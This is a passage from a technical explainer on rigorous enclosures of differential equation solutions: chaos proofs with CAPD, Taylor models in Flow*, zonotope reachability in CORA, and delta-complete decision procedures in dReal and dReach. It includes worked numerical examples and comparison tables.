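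A tilted box is still convex, so it fits a curved set such as Eijgenraam's parabola poorly. Taylor models can represent curved sets, but wrapping also enlarges their remainder intervals, which requires counterparts of these remedies, called shrink wrapping and preconditioning.

### Growth that no solver can remove

Some of the widening is unavoidable, because an enclosure that contains two solutions has to widen at least as fast as they separate. In a chaotic system, nearby solutions separate exponentially until they are as far apart as the system's range of motion allows. If a small distance between them grows like e^(λt), the bounds lose λ/ln 10, or about 0.43λ, decimal digits of accuracy per unit of time.

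The standard example is the system that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

x' = 10(y − x), y' = x(28 − z) − y, z' = xy − (8/3)z.

*A lower-bound estimate of the Lyapunov dimension for the global attractor* (2019) cites estimates of how long a computed Lorenz trajectory stays close to the true one. With 16 significant digits, the error stays below 10⁻⁸ until about time 26 and below 10⁻⁴ until about time 36. The computation therefore loses four digits of accuracy over those ten units of time, or 0.4 digits per unit. These figures apply to ordinary approximations, not enclosures.

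*Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn, 2016) reports using the CAPD library to enclose a trajectory of the Lorenz system, with 2.5 in place of 8/3. The run started from the single state (15, 15, 36) and used ordinary double-precision arithmetic. After 25 units of time, the width of the enclosure blew up and the computation failed. An error of 10⁻¹⁵ growing at 0.4 digits per unit would take about 37 units to reach size 1. The comparison is rough because the constants differ, but it suggests that real divergence accounts for much of the growth and overestimation for the rest.

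Computing with more digits makes it possible to follow a trajectory for longer. At the same rate, following one trajectory to time 1,000 would take about 400 digits, and CAPD offers arithmetic of any chosen precision. Extra digits don't help if the starting state is uncertain, because a sound enclosure has to contain the true solutions from every possible starting state, and solutions that start 0.01 apart can be about 1 apart after only 5 units of time.

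### What CAPD computes

CAPD (Computer Assisted Proofs in Dynamics) is a C++ library that Marian Mrozek began in the early 1990s for a proof of chaos in the Lorenz system. Mrozek's students and their successors at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków developed it further. *CAPD::DynSys* (Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues, 2020) describes the part that solves differential equations. An early version relied on logarithmic norms and was slow. Around 2000 the developers added Lohner's algorithm.

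CAPD usually stores a set as a doubleton,

x + C·r₀ + Q·q.

The first product carries the starting box r₀ along with the motion. The solver adds new errors to the second product, so it never has to invert C, and the edges in C can become nearly parallel without harm. The accumulated errors are usually small, and only the second product goes through the QR step. In the numerical tests that *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) cites, the doubleton was the most efficient of Lohner's set representations. A tripleton encloses the errors in two differently shaped sets and uses their intersection. Sets with polynomial boundaries can be more accurate, but *Recent advances in rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2021) notes that the computation they require grows quickly with the dimension and the degree.

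The width of the bounds also depends on how the user describes the starting set. Kapela and colleagues follow a pendulum, x'' = −sin x, from a line segment of states between (2, 3) and (3, 2). After two units of time, the computed position range is [7.82, 8.34] if the set is stored as a tilted segment, and [4.42, 11.74], about 14 times as wide, if it is stored as the upright square around that segment. Both results are correct, but the second is wider because the solver has to follow the whole square, and most of its states are not on the segment.

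CAPD also encloses derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state. These form a matrix V that obeys the variational equation

V' = Df(x)·V,

where Df is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and V starts as the identity matrix. The derivatives give the rate and direction in which neighbouring solutions separate, and a proof needs them to show that a periodic orbit is unique nearby or that it is stable. For n variables, V adds n² unknowns. Treating them as an ordinary larger system gives a complexity of order n⁶, while CAPD's specialized algorithm uses the structure of the equation and needs order n³. For ten variables, the ratio between the two is about a thousand.

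Many proofs use a Poincaré map, which sends each point where a trajectory crosses a chosen surface to the point where it next crosses. This reduces a continuous motion in three dimensions to a repeated map in two. Different points of a set reach the surface at different times, so CAPD has to bound the crossing time as well as the crossing point.

Small amounts of wrapping can decide whether such a proof succeeds. Galias and Zgliczyński's proof of chaos in the Lorenz system requires a coordinate of the second crossing, measured along tilted axes, to have absolute value below 3.6. Kapela and colleagues first computed a box along the original axes and then converted it to the tilted ones. This gave [−4.16, −0.13], which extends past −3.6 and so doesn't prove the inequality. CAPD proved it by working in the tilted axes from the start, which gave [−3.18, −1.19].

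Kapela and colleagues report that CAPD performs well with up to 80 variables, in proofs about bodies that chase one another along a common orbit under gravity. They add that the starting sets must not be too big or the integration times too long.

### Proofs about all future time

A proof about all future time may need only a short integration. Kapela and colleagues demonstrate this on the Rössler system, another standard example of chaos:

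x' = −(y + z), y' = x + 0.2y, z' = 0.2 + z(x − 5.7).

The proof uses crossings of the plane x = 0 with x increasing, in the rectangle where y is between −10.7 and −2.7 and z is between 0.028 and 0.034. The program cuts this rectangle into 150 strips and encloses the next crossing from each strip. All the enclosures lie inside the original rectangle, so every trajectory that starts there keeps returning to it forever. The computation follows each strip for only one loop and takes less than a second.

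A similar argument proves chaos. *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) uses two smaller pieces of the rectangle, M with y from −8.4 to −7.6 and N with y from −5.7 to −4.6. After two returns, one end of M lands to the left of both pieces and the other to the right, so by continuity the image of M stretches across both. The image of N also stretches across both. Therefore, for any sequence of Ms and Ns, even a random one, some trajectory visits the pieces in that order. Bounds on the derivatives show that there is exactly one such trajectory for each sequence that is infinite in both past and future. The check takes under two seconds.

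Capiński, Llavayol and Passeggi (2026), in *Rotational Chaos in the Driven Pendulum*, prove chaos for a pendulum under a periodic force. For one choice of constants, they show that the pendulum has periodic motions with every fractional average rotation rate in a range that spans two full turns per forcing period. They also prove that this kind of chaos exists for more than 96.55% of force strengths between 1.0 and 1.5, with the other constants fixed. Their method avoids long integrations over a whole range of force strengths, which they say quickly accumulate large errors.

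These proofs establish that chaotic trajectories exist, but not that a typical trajectory is chaotic. Caby (2026), in *Existence of SRB Measures for Some Rössler Systems*, notes that the chaotic trajectories typically fill no volume and may coexist with a stable periodic orbit. A stronger result is the existence of a Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measure with a positive rate of separation between nearby trajectories. For a set of starting states with positive volume, such a measure gives the long-run share of time that trajectories spend in each part of an attractor, the set they settle onto.

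The field's best-known result, Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations have a chaotic attractor at the classical constants, reaches this level. Tucker produced the proof around 2000 with code separate from CAPD. According to Immler, who later enclosed the attractor with a formally verified solver, the proof settled a conjecture on Stephen Smale's list of eighteen problems for the twenty-first century.

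Tucker's program enclosed the return map on many small rectangles. It also checked that a cone of directions at each point maps into the cone at the next point, and that vectors inside the cones grow over time. These conditions are inequalities that hold with some margin, so a finite interval computation can prove them. Near the equilibrium at the origin, return times have no upper limit and step-by-step integration fails, so Tucker handled that region with a separate analytic argument. Later work showed that an attractor of this type supports an SRB measure.

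The same strategy fails for the Rössler system because its return map folds, and no suitable cones exist near the fold. Caby instead looked for values of c, the constant equal to 5.7 above, at which two curves on the crossing plane touch without crossing. One curve consists of states that approach a certain periodic orbit, and the other of states that leave it. Caby used CAPD's bounds on first and second derivatives to prove that the curves touch this way for some c between 5.70005464309 and 5.70005464312. Each check takes a few seconds. Earlier theorems then imply that the system has an attractor with an SRB measure for a set of c values that has positive total length and lies within 6 × 10⁻⁵ of 5.7. Caby rechecked the inequalities with Kv, a separate library, and formalized the criterion for contact in the proof assistant Lean.

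These are small attractors near the point of contact, and Caby does not identify them with the large one that appears in simulations. The question remains open at c = 5.7 itself. Caby cites work by Galias in which changing the two constants equal to 0.2 together by less than 2 × 10⁻²² gives the system a stable periodic orbit. The existence of an SRB measure at exactly 5.7 therefore can't be proved, as it was for Lorenz, from inequalities that still hold when the constants change slightly.

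## How do Flow* and CORA follow a whole set of starting states?

Proofs that use CAPD mostly work by cutting a set into small pieces and following each piece for a short time. An engineer checking a controller usually starts from a larger set, because sensors measure quantities such as a car's position and speed only to within some margin. The engineer then has to follow the whole set for many steps, and Flow* and CORA are two tools for doing this. Flow* approximates the solution with a polynomial, while CORA replaces the differential equation with a simpler one and encloses the difference. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) calls Flow*'s approach abstraction in solution space and CORA's abstraction in state space.

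### Arithmetic on Taylor models

Flow* works with Taylor models, which Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed in the 1990s, partly to analyse particle accelerators. A Taylor model of order k for a function f on a domain D is a polynomial p of degree at most k together with a remainder interval I, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. For two models p + I and q + J on the same domain, the rules are:

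- **Addition:** add the polynomials and add the intervals.
- **Multiplication:** multiply the polynomials. The new remainder is B(p)·J + B(q)·I + I·J, where B(p) is an interval that contains every value of p on D. Then bound any terms of degree above k over D and move that bound into the remainder.
- **Integration over time:** integrate the polynomial exactly, multiply I by the range of elapsed time, and treat terms of too high a degree as before.

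Neher and colleagues illustrate multiplication with eˣ and cos x for x between −0.693 and 0.693. Their models of order 2 are

eˣ ∈ 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112],

cos x ∈ 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010].

The polynomials multiply to 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4, since the x² terms cancel. The last two terms exceed order 2 and go into the remainder, which has five parts:

| Part of the new remainder | Bound, rounded outwards |
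|---|---|
| −x³/2 | [−0.167, 0.167] |
| −x⁴/4 | [−0.058, 0] |
| Polynomial of eˣ times remainder of cos x | [0, 0.020] |
| Polynomial of cos x times remainder of eˣ | [−0.112, 0.112] |
| Remainder times remainder | [−0.002, 0.002] |

The sum gives eˣ·cos x ∈ 1 + x + [−0.339, 0.301]. (Neher and colleagues print [−0.295, 0.485], apparently because two of their products use 0.1 instead of 0.010.) The true error of 1 + x on this domain ranges from −0.155 to 0.078.

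If a program now subtracts x, the Taylor model becomes 1 + [−0.339, 0.301], which is 0.64 wide. Interval arithmetic would have stored the product as [0.384, 2], without recording how it varies with x, so subtracting [−0.694, 0.694] would give a range about 3 wide. Taylor models reduce this dependency problem by keeping x in the polynomial, where terms in x can cancel in later operations, and only the remainder behaves like an ordinary interval.

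A higher order usually makes the remainder smaller. *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, 2012) gives a function of two variables for which raising the order from 3 to 4 reduces the remainder from ±1 to ±0.1. A smaller domain also helps, because the truncation part of an order-k model's remainder shrinks roughly as the (k + 1)th power of the domain's size. Halving the domain's size in an order-4 model therefore makes that part about 32 times smaller.

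Substituting one model into another gives a guaranteed bound only if the outer model holds over the full range of the inner one. For example, substituting the model of cos x into the model of eˣ gives [2.339, 2.662] for e^(cos x) at x = 0, which misses the true value e ≈ 2.718. The model of eˣ holds only for arguments up to 0.693, but cos x reaches 1. Neher and colleagues fix this by computing the remainder of eˣ over [−1, 1], which widens the remainder from ±0.112 to ±0.454.

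### Keeping the starting state as a variable

To solve a differential equation, the solver treats both the time t and the starting state as variables of the polynomial. Neher and colleagues work through the system

u' = v, v' = u²,

with u starting between 0.95 and 1.05 and v between −1.05 and −0.95. They write the starting state as u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, where a and b lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The solver applies the Picard operator to these polynomials repeatedly and drops every term above degree 3. After three rounds the polynomial for u is

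1 + a − t + bt + t²/2 + at² − t³/3,

and a further round would not change it. The solver then guesses remainder intervals for u and v and confirms them with the Picard test. For a step of 0.1, the state at the end is

u ∈ 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079],

v ∈ −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a² + [−0.000176, 0.000161].

If t is kept as a variable, the same polynomials and remainders cover every instant of the step, so they form one segment of a flowpipe. The formulas evaluated at the end of the step give the starting set for the next. The formulas for u and v both contain the original a and b, so the solver keeps the relation between u and v that an upright box would lose. The term 0.1a² curves the edges of the set, which a tilted box can't represent because its edges are straight.

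The oscillator shows how this affects wrapping. If it starts at x = 1 + a and v = b, then after turning through an angle h its position is (1 + a)·cos h + b·sin h, and its velocity has a similar formula. The next step substitutes these formulas into its own, which adds the angles. After a full turn the polynomials are 1 + a and b again, so the set has its original size, without the growth that upright boxes cause.

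The polynomial avoids the wrapping effect because the solver never has to repackage it, but the remainder does not, because it is an upright box. Makino and Berz, in *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations*, conclude from the lack of repackaging that there is no wrapping effect, which is true only of the polynomial. The basic method carries the remainder from step to step much as Moore's original method carried the whole enclosure. Neher and colleagues note that the remainder's width can never decrease and often grows exponentially, and they do not consider the basic method very useful in practice.

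### Two ways to control the remainder

Berz and Makino proposed shrink wrapping as a remedy. It enlarges the polynomial's range slightly to cover the remainder, then sets the remainder to zero. The new set is at least as large as the old one, but later operations on it can give tighter bounds. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, gives a small example. Squaring the model x + [−0.1, 0.1], with x between −1 and 1, by the multiplication rule gives the range [−0.21, 1.21], because the rule treats the two copies of the remainder as independent. The model 1.1x, with no remainder, covers exactly the same starting values, and its square ranges over [0, 1.21]. Bünger adds that only numerical experience supports the method's efficiency and that a complete error analysis is still missing.

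Bünger also found that the original theorem is wrong. Berz and Makino first normalize the polynomial so that it is close to the identity, then multiply its output by a factor q slightly above 1. One counterexample is the polynomial that sends (x, y) to (x, y + 0.1(x² − y²)) on the square from −1 to 1, with a remainder of ±0.005 in each coordinate. The original formula gives q ≈ 1.0069. The corner (1, 1) maps to itself, so with the remainder the set includes (0.995, 1.005). The enlarged polynomial reaches that point only for y ≈ 1.0005, which lies outside the square, so the result is no longer an enclosure. The proof assumes that multiplying a set by q moves its boundary outwards along every axis, which holds for a box around zero but can fail for a curved set.

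Bünger's corrected version stretches the inputs instead. It applies the unchanged polynomial to a larger square, with

q = 1 + r/(1 − nt),

where r is the size of the remainder, n is the number of variables, and t bounds the derivatives of the polynomial's deviation from the identity on the larger square. In the example q is about 1.0084. Both versions invert the linear part of the polynomial, so they can break down in the same way as the parallelepiped method.

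Preconditioning, which also comes from Berz and Makino, avoids this breakdown much as Lohner's QR method does. The solver writes the enclosure as a composition of two Taylor models. The right model maps the original a and b to intermediate variables, and the left model maps those to the current state. Berz and Makino stated, and Neher and colleagues proved, that integrating the differential equation changes only the left model. The solver can therefore keep the left model simple and put the complications in the right one.

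In the example above, the linear part of u and v after one step has the columns (1.01, 0.19) and (0.1, 1.01). A QR factorization turns the axes by about 10.7 degrees, so that the first axis points along the first column. The new left model contains only the centre and this rotation. The right model holds everything else, including the a² term and the remainders, expressed in the turned axes. Its values stay within ±0.0658 along the first axis and ±0.0492 along the second, so the next step starts from a tilted rectangle of that size. The rectangle has to contain all values of the right model, for the same reason that e^(cos x) failed above.

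Neher and colleagues say that the advantage of preconditioning becomes apparent only after several steps. After two steps, the remainder of u is wider with preconditioning (0.00076) than without it (0.00028).

### How Taylor models compare with interval methods

Neher and colleagues ran the system u' = v, v' = u² in AWA, Lohner's interval solver, and COSY Infinity, the Taylor model software of Berz and Makino. Both programs used expansions of order 18 and QR factorizations. At first their enclosures were about equally good. AWA's boxes then began to grow, and it could not continue past time 3.75, while COSY Infinity continued to time 6. Neher and colleagues attribute the difference to the curved sets that Taylor models can represent.

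Makino and Berz had reported the same pattern. On a predator–prey model with a starting box 0.1 wide, AWA could not complete one cycle, but their Taylor model integrator could, with about the same computing time per run. On the Lorenz system, with a starting box 0.02 wide in each coordinate, AWA broke down around time 1.5, while their integrator continued past time 5.

On linear systems the advantage disappears, because a box of starting states remains a parallelepiped and never bends. Neher and colleagues tested three linear systems with three variables up to time 100. In one, solutions only contract, in another they only rotate, and the third combines the two. The results were:

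| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright boxes | tight | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
| Parallelepipeds | stopped at 52.6 | tight | stopped at 75.2 |
| QR intervals | tight | tight | tight |
| Basic Taylor models | ±10²² | ±10³⁶ | ±10⁴³ |
| Taylor models with shrink wrapping | ±10¹¹¹ | tight | ±10¹⁰⁷ |
| Taylor models with QR preconditioning | tight | tight | tight |

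Here "tight" means that the solver reached time 100 with narrow bounds, and the powers of ten give the rough size of the useless bounds. Each Taylor model method succeeds or fails along with the interval method it resembles. The one exception is the basic Taylor model, which fails on the contracting system for reasons Neher and colleagues could not explain. So on linear systems, the outcome depends on how the method treats the remainder, and the polynomial adds little. Neher and colleagues say that interval methods, where they succeed, are often faster, because calculations with polynomials in many variables take time.

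Flow* combines preconditioned Taylor models with automatic choices of step and order. In *Flow** (2013), Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan write that integrating nonlinear systems is often quite fragile, with many settings to adjust. The user sets a limit on the remainder in each step and a range of permitted step sizes. Flow* tries the longest step first and halves it until the Picard test succeeds within the limit. Alternatively, it fixes the step and raises the order, starting with the variables whose remainder is too large. A clock variable can stay at order 1 while a fast-changing one has a higher order. The 2013 version could not adapt the step and the order at the same time.

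Chen and colleagues compared Flow*, which uses Taylor models, with the interval solver VNODE-LP on ten continuous benchmarks. Flow* could follow the whole starting set at once, but VNODE-LP often failed on it, so they divided the set into small cells for VNODE-LP. When VNODE-LP then finished, its final bounds were about as wide as those of Flow*.

### CORA's linear approximation

CORA (Continuous Reachability Analyzer) is a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. Its basic set is the zonotope, which has a centre c and a list of vectors called generators:

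c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1.

In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram and three generally give a hexagon. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. Chen and colleagues point out that a Taylor model of order 1 describes a zonotope, and the affine arithmetic in Revol's tests also represents sets as zonotopes.

Zonotopes suit linear systems because the two operations required, multiplying a set by a matrix and adding two sets, take little computation. To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, a program multiplies the centre and each generator by that matrix. To add two zonotopes, meaning to add every point of one to every point of the other, it adds the centres and joins the lists of generators.

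For nonlinear systems, CORA uses a method from Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2008), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. One step proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a point x* near the middle of the states that the step will cover. The method estimates it by moving the current centre forward half a step.
2. Replace f(x) by its linear approximation f(x*) + A·(x − x*), where A is the matrix of partial derivatives at x*.
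3. Propagate the zonotope through the linear system. To cover the times in between, enclose the sets at the start and end of the step together and enlarge the result, since trajectories between them may curve.
4. Assume a limit on the linearization error and enlarge the set to allow for its effect.
5. Bound the actual error over the enlarged set, using second derivatives of f. If the bound is within the assumed limit, accept it. Otherwise split the zonotope in two and repeat the step for each part.
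6. Add the effect of the error to the result of the linear system. This is valid because the effects of separate inputs on a linear system add up.

The error and the set depend on each other, so the method has to start from a guess and check it, as in the Picard test.

The earlier example x' = x², with starting states from 1 to 1.25 and a step of 1/8, shows how the bound arises. Assume that x stays between 1 and 1.5, and let x* = 1.25. Then

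x² = 1.5625 + 2.5·(x − 1.25) + (x − 1.25)²,

and the last term, the linearization error, is at most 0.25² = 0.0625. Treat it as an unknown input between −0.0625 and 0.0625. The linear equation has an exact solution, and at the end of the step it gives x between 1.128 and 1.489. No state has left the assumed range on the way, so the bound is valid. The true range is [1.143, 1.481], so the enclosure is about 6% too wide.

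The linearization error grows with the square of the set's size. For a pendulum, whose equation contains sin x, linearizing over angles within 0.2 of x* gives an error of up to 0.02. Halving the range cuts this to 0.005. But if a set is too large in ten variables, halving it in each one makes 1,024 pieces.

*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) describes a variant that puts the error into the matrix. In the example above, x² equals 1.5625 + (x + 1.25)·(x − 1.25), and the factor x + 1.25 lies between 2.25 and 2.75. The equation becomes linear with an uncertain slope, and the error is zero at x* instead of having the same bound everywhere.

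### Why CORA has to discard generators

Each step adds a set of errors to the zonotope, which adds generators. With six variables, an error box adds six generators per step, or 6,000 after 1,000 steps. The order of a zonotope is the number of generators divided by the number of variables, so here it would exceed 1,000. Every later step has to multiply all of these generator vectors by a matrix.

CORA therefore limits the order. When a zonotope exceeds the limit, CORA encloses it in one with fewer generators, for instance by replacing the shortest ones with an upright box around their sum. This adds states that the system cannot reach, as any re-enclosure does. For example, the generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) span a square standing on its corner, and the upright box around it has twice the area. Replacing only short generators keeps the excess small, but the excess still accumulates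 over many steps as a form of wrapping.

A high order also makes splitting less effective. The method splits a zonotope in two by halving one generator and moving the centre by the halved generator in either direction. Both parts contain the whole zonotope spanned by the other generators, so when there are many of these, each part is almost as large as the original. Discarding generators first reduces the overlap but enlarges the set, so Althoff and colleagues recommend a compromise.

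The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), on a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, gives an idea of typical orders. An order of 20 was enough for a car under feedback control. That model has ten variables, so it allowed up to 200 generators. For two coupled Van der Pol oscillators, CORA used an order of 100.

### Strongly curved sets

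*Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* (Althoff, 2013) avoids so much splitting by approximating the dynamics with polynomials instead of linear functions. If the approximation keeps the second-order terms, only third-order terms remain to be bounded. For the pendulum with angles within 0.2 of x*, this lowers the error from 0.02 to about 0.0013. However, a quadratic function bends a zonotope into a shape that isn't a zonotope, so the method needs a more general kind of set.

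A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the factors. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, define it as a sum of generators, each multiplied by a product of powers of factors α₁, α₂ and so on between −1 and 1, plus an ordinary zonotope with its own factors β. Eijgenraam's parabola needs just one factor:

α·(1, 0) + α²·(0, 1), with α between −1 and 1.

This is exactly the curve y = x², whereas a convex enclosure would also include points off the curve. The α factors can appear in several generators, so they record how the coordinates depend on one another. Calculations with them are exact but take a lot of computation. The β factors, which each belong to one generator, represent the errors, for which faster and looser calculations are good enough.

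The earlier format for these sets stored a generator for every possible product of factors up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that makes 30,045,015 generators, even if all but one are zero. Kochdumper and Althoff store only the products that occur. They also show how to convert the set of any Taylor model into a polynomial zonotope without loss. The terms of the polynomial become generators with α factors, and the remainder interval becomes generators with β factors. Flow* and CORA can therefore represent the same curved sets, although they compute them differently. In their numerical examples, Kochdumper and Althoff found that sparse polynomial zonotopes substantially reduced wrapping and took less computing time than ordinary zonotopes.

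In the 2026 competition, linearization in CORA was enough for a seven-variable model of enzyme reactions when the starting box extended 0.01 or 0.05 to each side of the centre, but a box extending 0.1 required the polynomial version. Polynomials alone were not enough for the coupled oscillators, so CORA's team also split the starting set into 13 parts and placed two artificial surfaces across the flow to shrink the set as it passed. The team reports that the computed set would have exploded in size without the surfaces.

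### Related tools

Most other tools in this area use a form of Taylor model. Ariadne, a C++ library, computes Taylor enclosures by series expansion or Picard iteration and controls rounding in every operation. JuliaReach, written in Julia, first computes a Taylor polynomial without a guarantee, then looks for a remainder that passes the Picard test, enlarging the remainder or shortening the step if necessary. *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) presents a Python framework that combines left and right Taylor models with shrink wrapping, citing Bünger's correction, and adds probabilistic bounds for systems with random disturbances.

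Flow* was not among the six tools in the 2026 competition for nonlinear systems. CROWN-Reach, a tool for systems with neural-network controllers, still uses it to enclose the motion of the plant (the physical system under control).

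## What does dReal prove when it answers?

Flow* and CORA enclose every state a system can reach, and the user then compares the result with the unsafe states. dReal, a solver from Carnegie Mellon University, instead takes a logical formula over real numbers and searches for values of the variables that satisfy it. To check a system, an engineer writes a formula that describes a run ending in an unsafe state. If no values satisfy the formula, no such run exists.

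dReal is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. The formula it checks can join equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". It can contain polynomials, exponentials, sines and, in versions that support them, solutions of differential equations. Each solution is treated as a function of the starting state and the elapsed time, and the user doesn't have to supply an explicit expression for it.

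No algorithm can answer such questions exactly in every case. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds only when x is a whole number, so formulas with sines can express equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide in general whether those have solutions. dReal requires a bounded range for every variable, but numerical methods still can't settle exact equality, because computing more digits of a quantity never proves that it is exactly zero.

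### A question with a computable answer

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid this difficulty by changing the question. They first rewrite every constraint as an equation f = 0. An inequality g ≥ 0, for instance, becomes g − u = 0 with a new variable u that can't be negative. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the delta-weakening of the formula replaces each f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ. The solver then returns one of two answers:

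- **unsat:** the original formula has no solution.
- **delta-sat:** the weakened formula has a solution.

Every solution of the original formula also satisfies the weakened one, so at least one answer is always correct. If only the weakened formula has a solution, both answers are correct and the solver may return either. A solver is delta-complete if it always returns a correct answer.

The proof that this is possible uses a grid. For a formula with a single equation f = 0, the grid is fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point, and f is computed at every grid point to within δ/8. If some computed value is smaller than δ/2 in size, the true value there is smaller than 5δ/8 in size, and the answer is delta-sat. Otherwise f is at least 3δ/8 in size at every grid point and more than δ/8 everywhere else, so it is never zero and the answer is unsat.

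The same argument leads to the complexity results. With polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions, the problem is NP-complete, like Boolean satisfiability. A correctly guessed grid point is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. With differential equations whose right-hand sides are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two states, the problem is in PSPACE, so it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. For some of these equations the problem is PSPACE-complete, because solving the equation is already that hard. Both results assume a fixed set of functions and a common bound on the ranges of the variables.

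### Branch and prune

Checking a whole grid is impractical. If f changes no faster than its inputs and δ is 0.001, a range of length 1 needs about 2,000 grid points, and ten such variables need about 10³³. dReal instead removes large regions at once, by a method called branch-and-prune. It starts with a list that contains one box, the full range of every variable, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and prune it, which means cutting away parts where interval arithmetic shows that some equation can't hold.
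2. If nothing remains, discard the box.
3. If the interval bound on every f over the remaining box is narrower than δ, stop and return delta-sat.
4. Otherwise split the box in two and put both halves on the list.

If the list runs out, the answer is unsat.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke illustrate pruning with x − y² = 0, for x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. When y is in [2, 4], the left side lies in [1, 2] − [4, 16] = [−15, −2]. This interval doesn't contain zero, so one evaluation removes half the box. They prove that the whole method is delta-complete, given a small enough stopping size, exactly when pruning meets three conditions. Pruning must never enlarge a box, or the search might never end; remove a solution, or unsat could be wrong; or keep a box on which interval arithmetic rules out zero, or delta-sat could be wrong.

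For formulas that contain "or", a Boolean solver chooses which alternatives should hold, and branch-and-prune checks the resulting list of equations. dReal returns unsat only after every combination has failed.

Gao, Kong and Clarke (2019), in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, a paper they first presented in 2013, extend pruning to differential equations. A solution links the starting state, the elapsed time and the final state, so bounds on any two of these narrow the third:

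- **Forward pruning** encloses all solutions from the starting box and removes final states outside the enclosure.
- **Backward pruning** runs the equation in reverse from the final box and removes starting states outside that enclosure.
- **Time pruning** cuts the time range into slices and removes those in which the enclosure misses the final box.

dReal repeats all three until nothing changes. It took the enclosures from CAPD, so the soundness of unsat depended on CAPD's bounds.

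### A falling body with three limits

A body falls from rest at a height of 10 metres without air resistance, so its height x and velocity v satisfy x' = v and v' = −9.8. Can it reach 5 metres or lower within the first second? Its height after t seconds is 10 − 4.9t², which is still 5.1 metres at t = 1, so the answer is no.

A solver can show this without that formula. The unknowns are a time t between 0 and 1 and the height x at that time. The speed stays at or below 9.8 m/s during the first second, so the body needs at least 5/9.8 ≈ 0.51 seconds to fall 5 metres, and time pruning removes all earlier times. The solver then encloses the motion in slices of 0.1 seconds. At 0.9 seconds the height is about 6.03 metres, and in the last slice the body can fall by at most 0.98 metres, so it stays above 5.05 metres. It is higher in the earlier slices. No possible time remains, so the answer is unsat.

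If we raise the limit to 5.0995 metres, the body still doesn't reach it, but the margin is only 0.0005 metres. With δ = 0.001, the weakened formula has a solution at t = 1 and x = 5.0995, because this x differs from the true height by less than δ. Time slices of 0.1 seconds are too coarse to prove that the body stays above the limit. Slices of 0.01 seconds give a lower bound of 5.09951 metres, which is just enough for unsat, but a solver that stops splitting earlier returns delta-sat. The body does pass a third limit, 5.2 metres.

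| Limit in metres | True motion | Correct answers for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | stays 0.1 above the limit | unsat only |
| 5.0995 | stays 0.0005 above the limit | unsat or delta-sat |
| 5.2 | passes the limit | delta-sat only |

After unsat, the engineer can conclude that the body stays above the limit throughout the second, regardless of δ. After delta-sat, the engineer knows only that the body passes the limit or would pass it if the constraints were looser by 0.001. Rerunning with a smaller δ can distinguish the two cases. At δ = 0.0001, unsat is the only correct answer for the limit of 5.0995. To prove a real violation, the engineer can enclose one particular run. If the enclosure of the height at t = 1 lies entirely below 5.2, the body has passed that limit.

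Gao, Avigad and Clarke argue that a delta-sat answer to a safety question is useful in itself, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe. This is reasonable when δ matches a real disturbance, but δ loosens each constraint separately and does not limit the combined effect. In the example, the height may differ from the solution by δ and the limit may rise by δ, so delta-sat is possible for any margin up to 0.002. If the formula also constrained the starting velocity to 0, loosening that constraint by 0.001 would let the height shift by 0.1 metres after 100 seconds.

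False alarms are also common in practice. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) compares solvers on formulas with functions such as sine and the exponential. With δ = 0.001, dReal returned unsat on 643 formulas and delta-sat on 558. The paper's own solver, Yices-TRA, returned unsat on 226 of those 558, so at least 40% of dReal's delta-sat answers were for formulas with no solution. A second run of dReal gave very similar results, which suggests that changing δ would not have helped much. An earlier comparison, *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018), found many cases in which dReal returned delta-sat with an error message that it had reached its numerical precision limit.

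These false alarms do not make an unsafe system look safe if the formula describes an unsafe run. The risk is different when the user wants a delta-sat answer. Gao, Kong and Clarke also describe using the solver to find parameter values that fit measured data, and these values may satisfy only the weakened formula. An optimizer rewarded for each delta-sat answer could exploit the weakened constraints much as Sims's swimmers exploited Euler's rule.

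### dReach and its bounded guarantee

A hybrid system moves continuously within modes and jumps between them. *dReach* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2015) turns safety questions about such systems into formulas for dReal. The user supplies the model, the unsafe states, a time limit for each mode, a maximum number of jumps and δ. dReach creates separate variables for the state at the start and end of each stage between jumps. It connects these variables with constraints for the motion and the jumps, and adds conditions that must hold throughout a stage.

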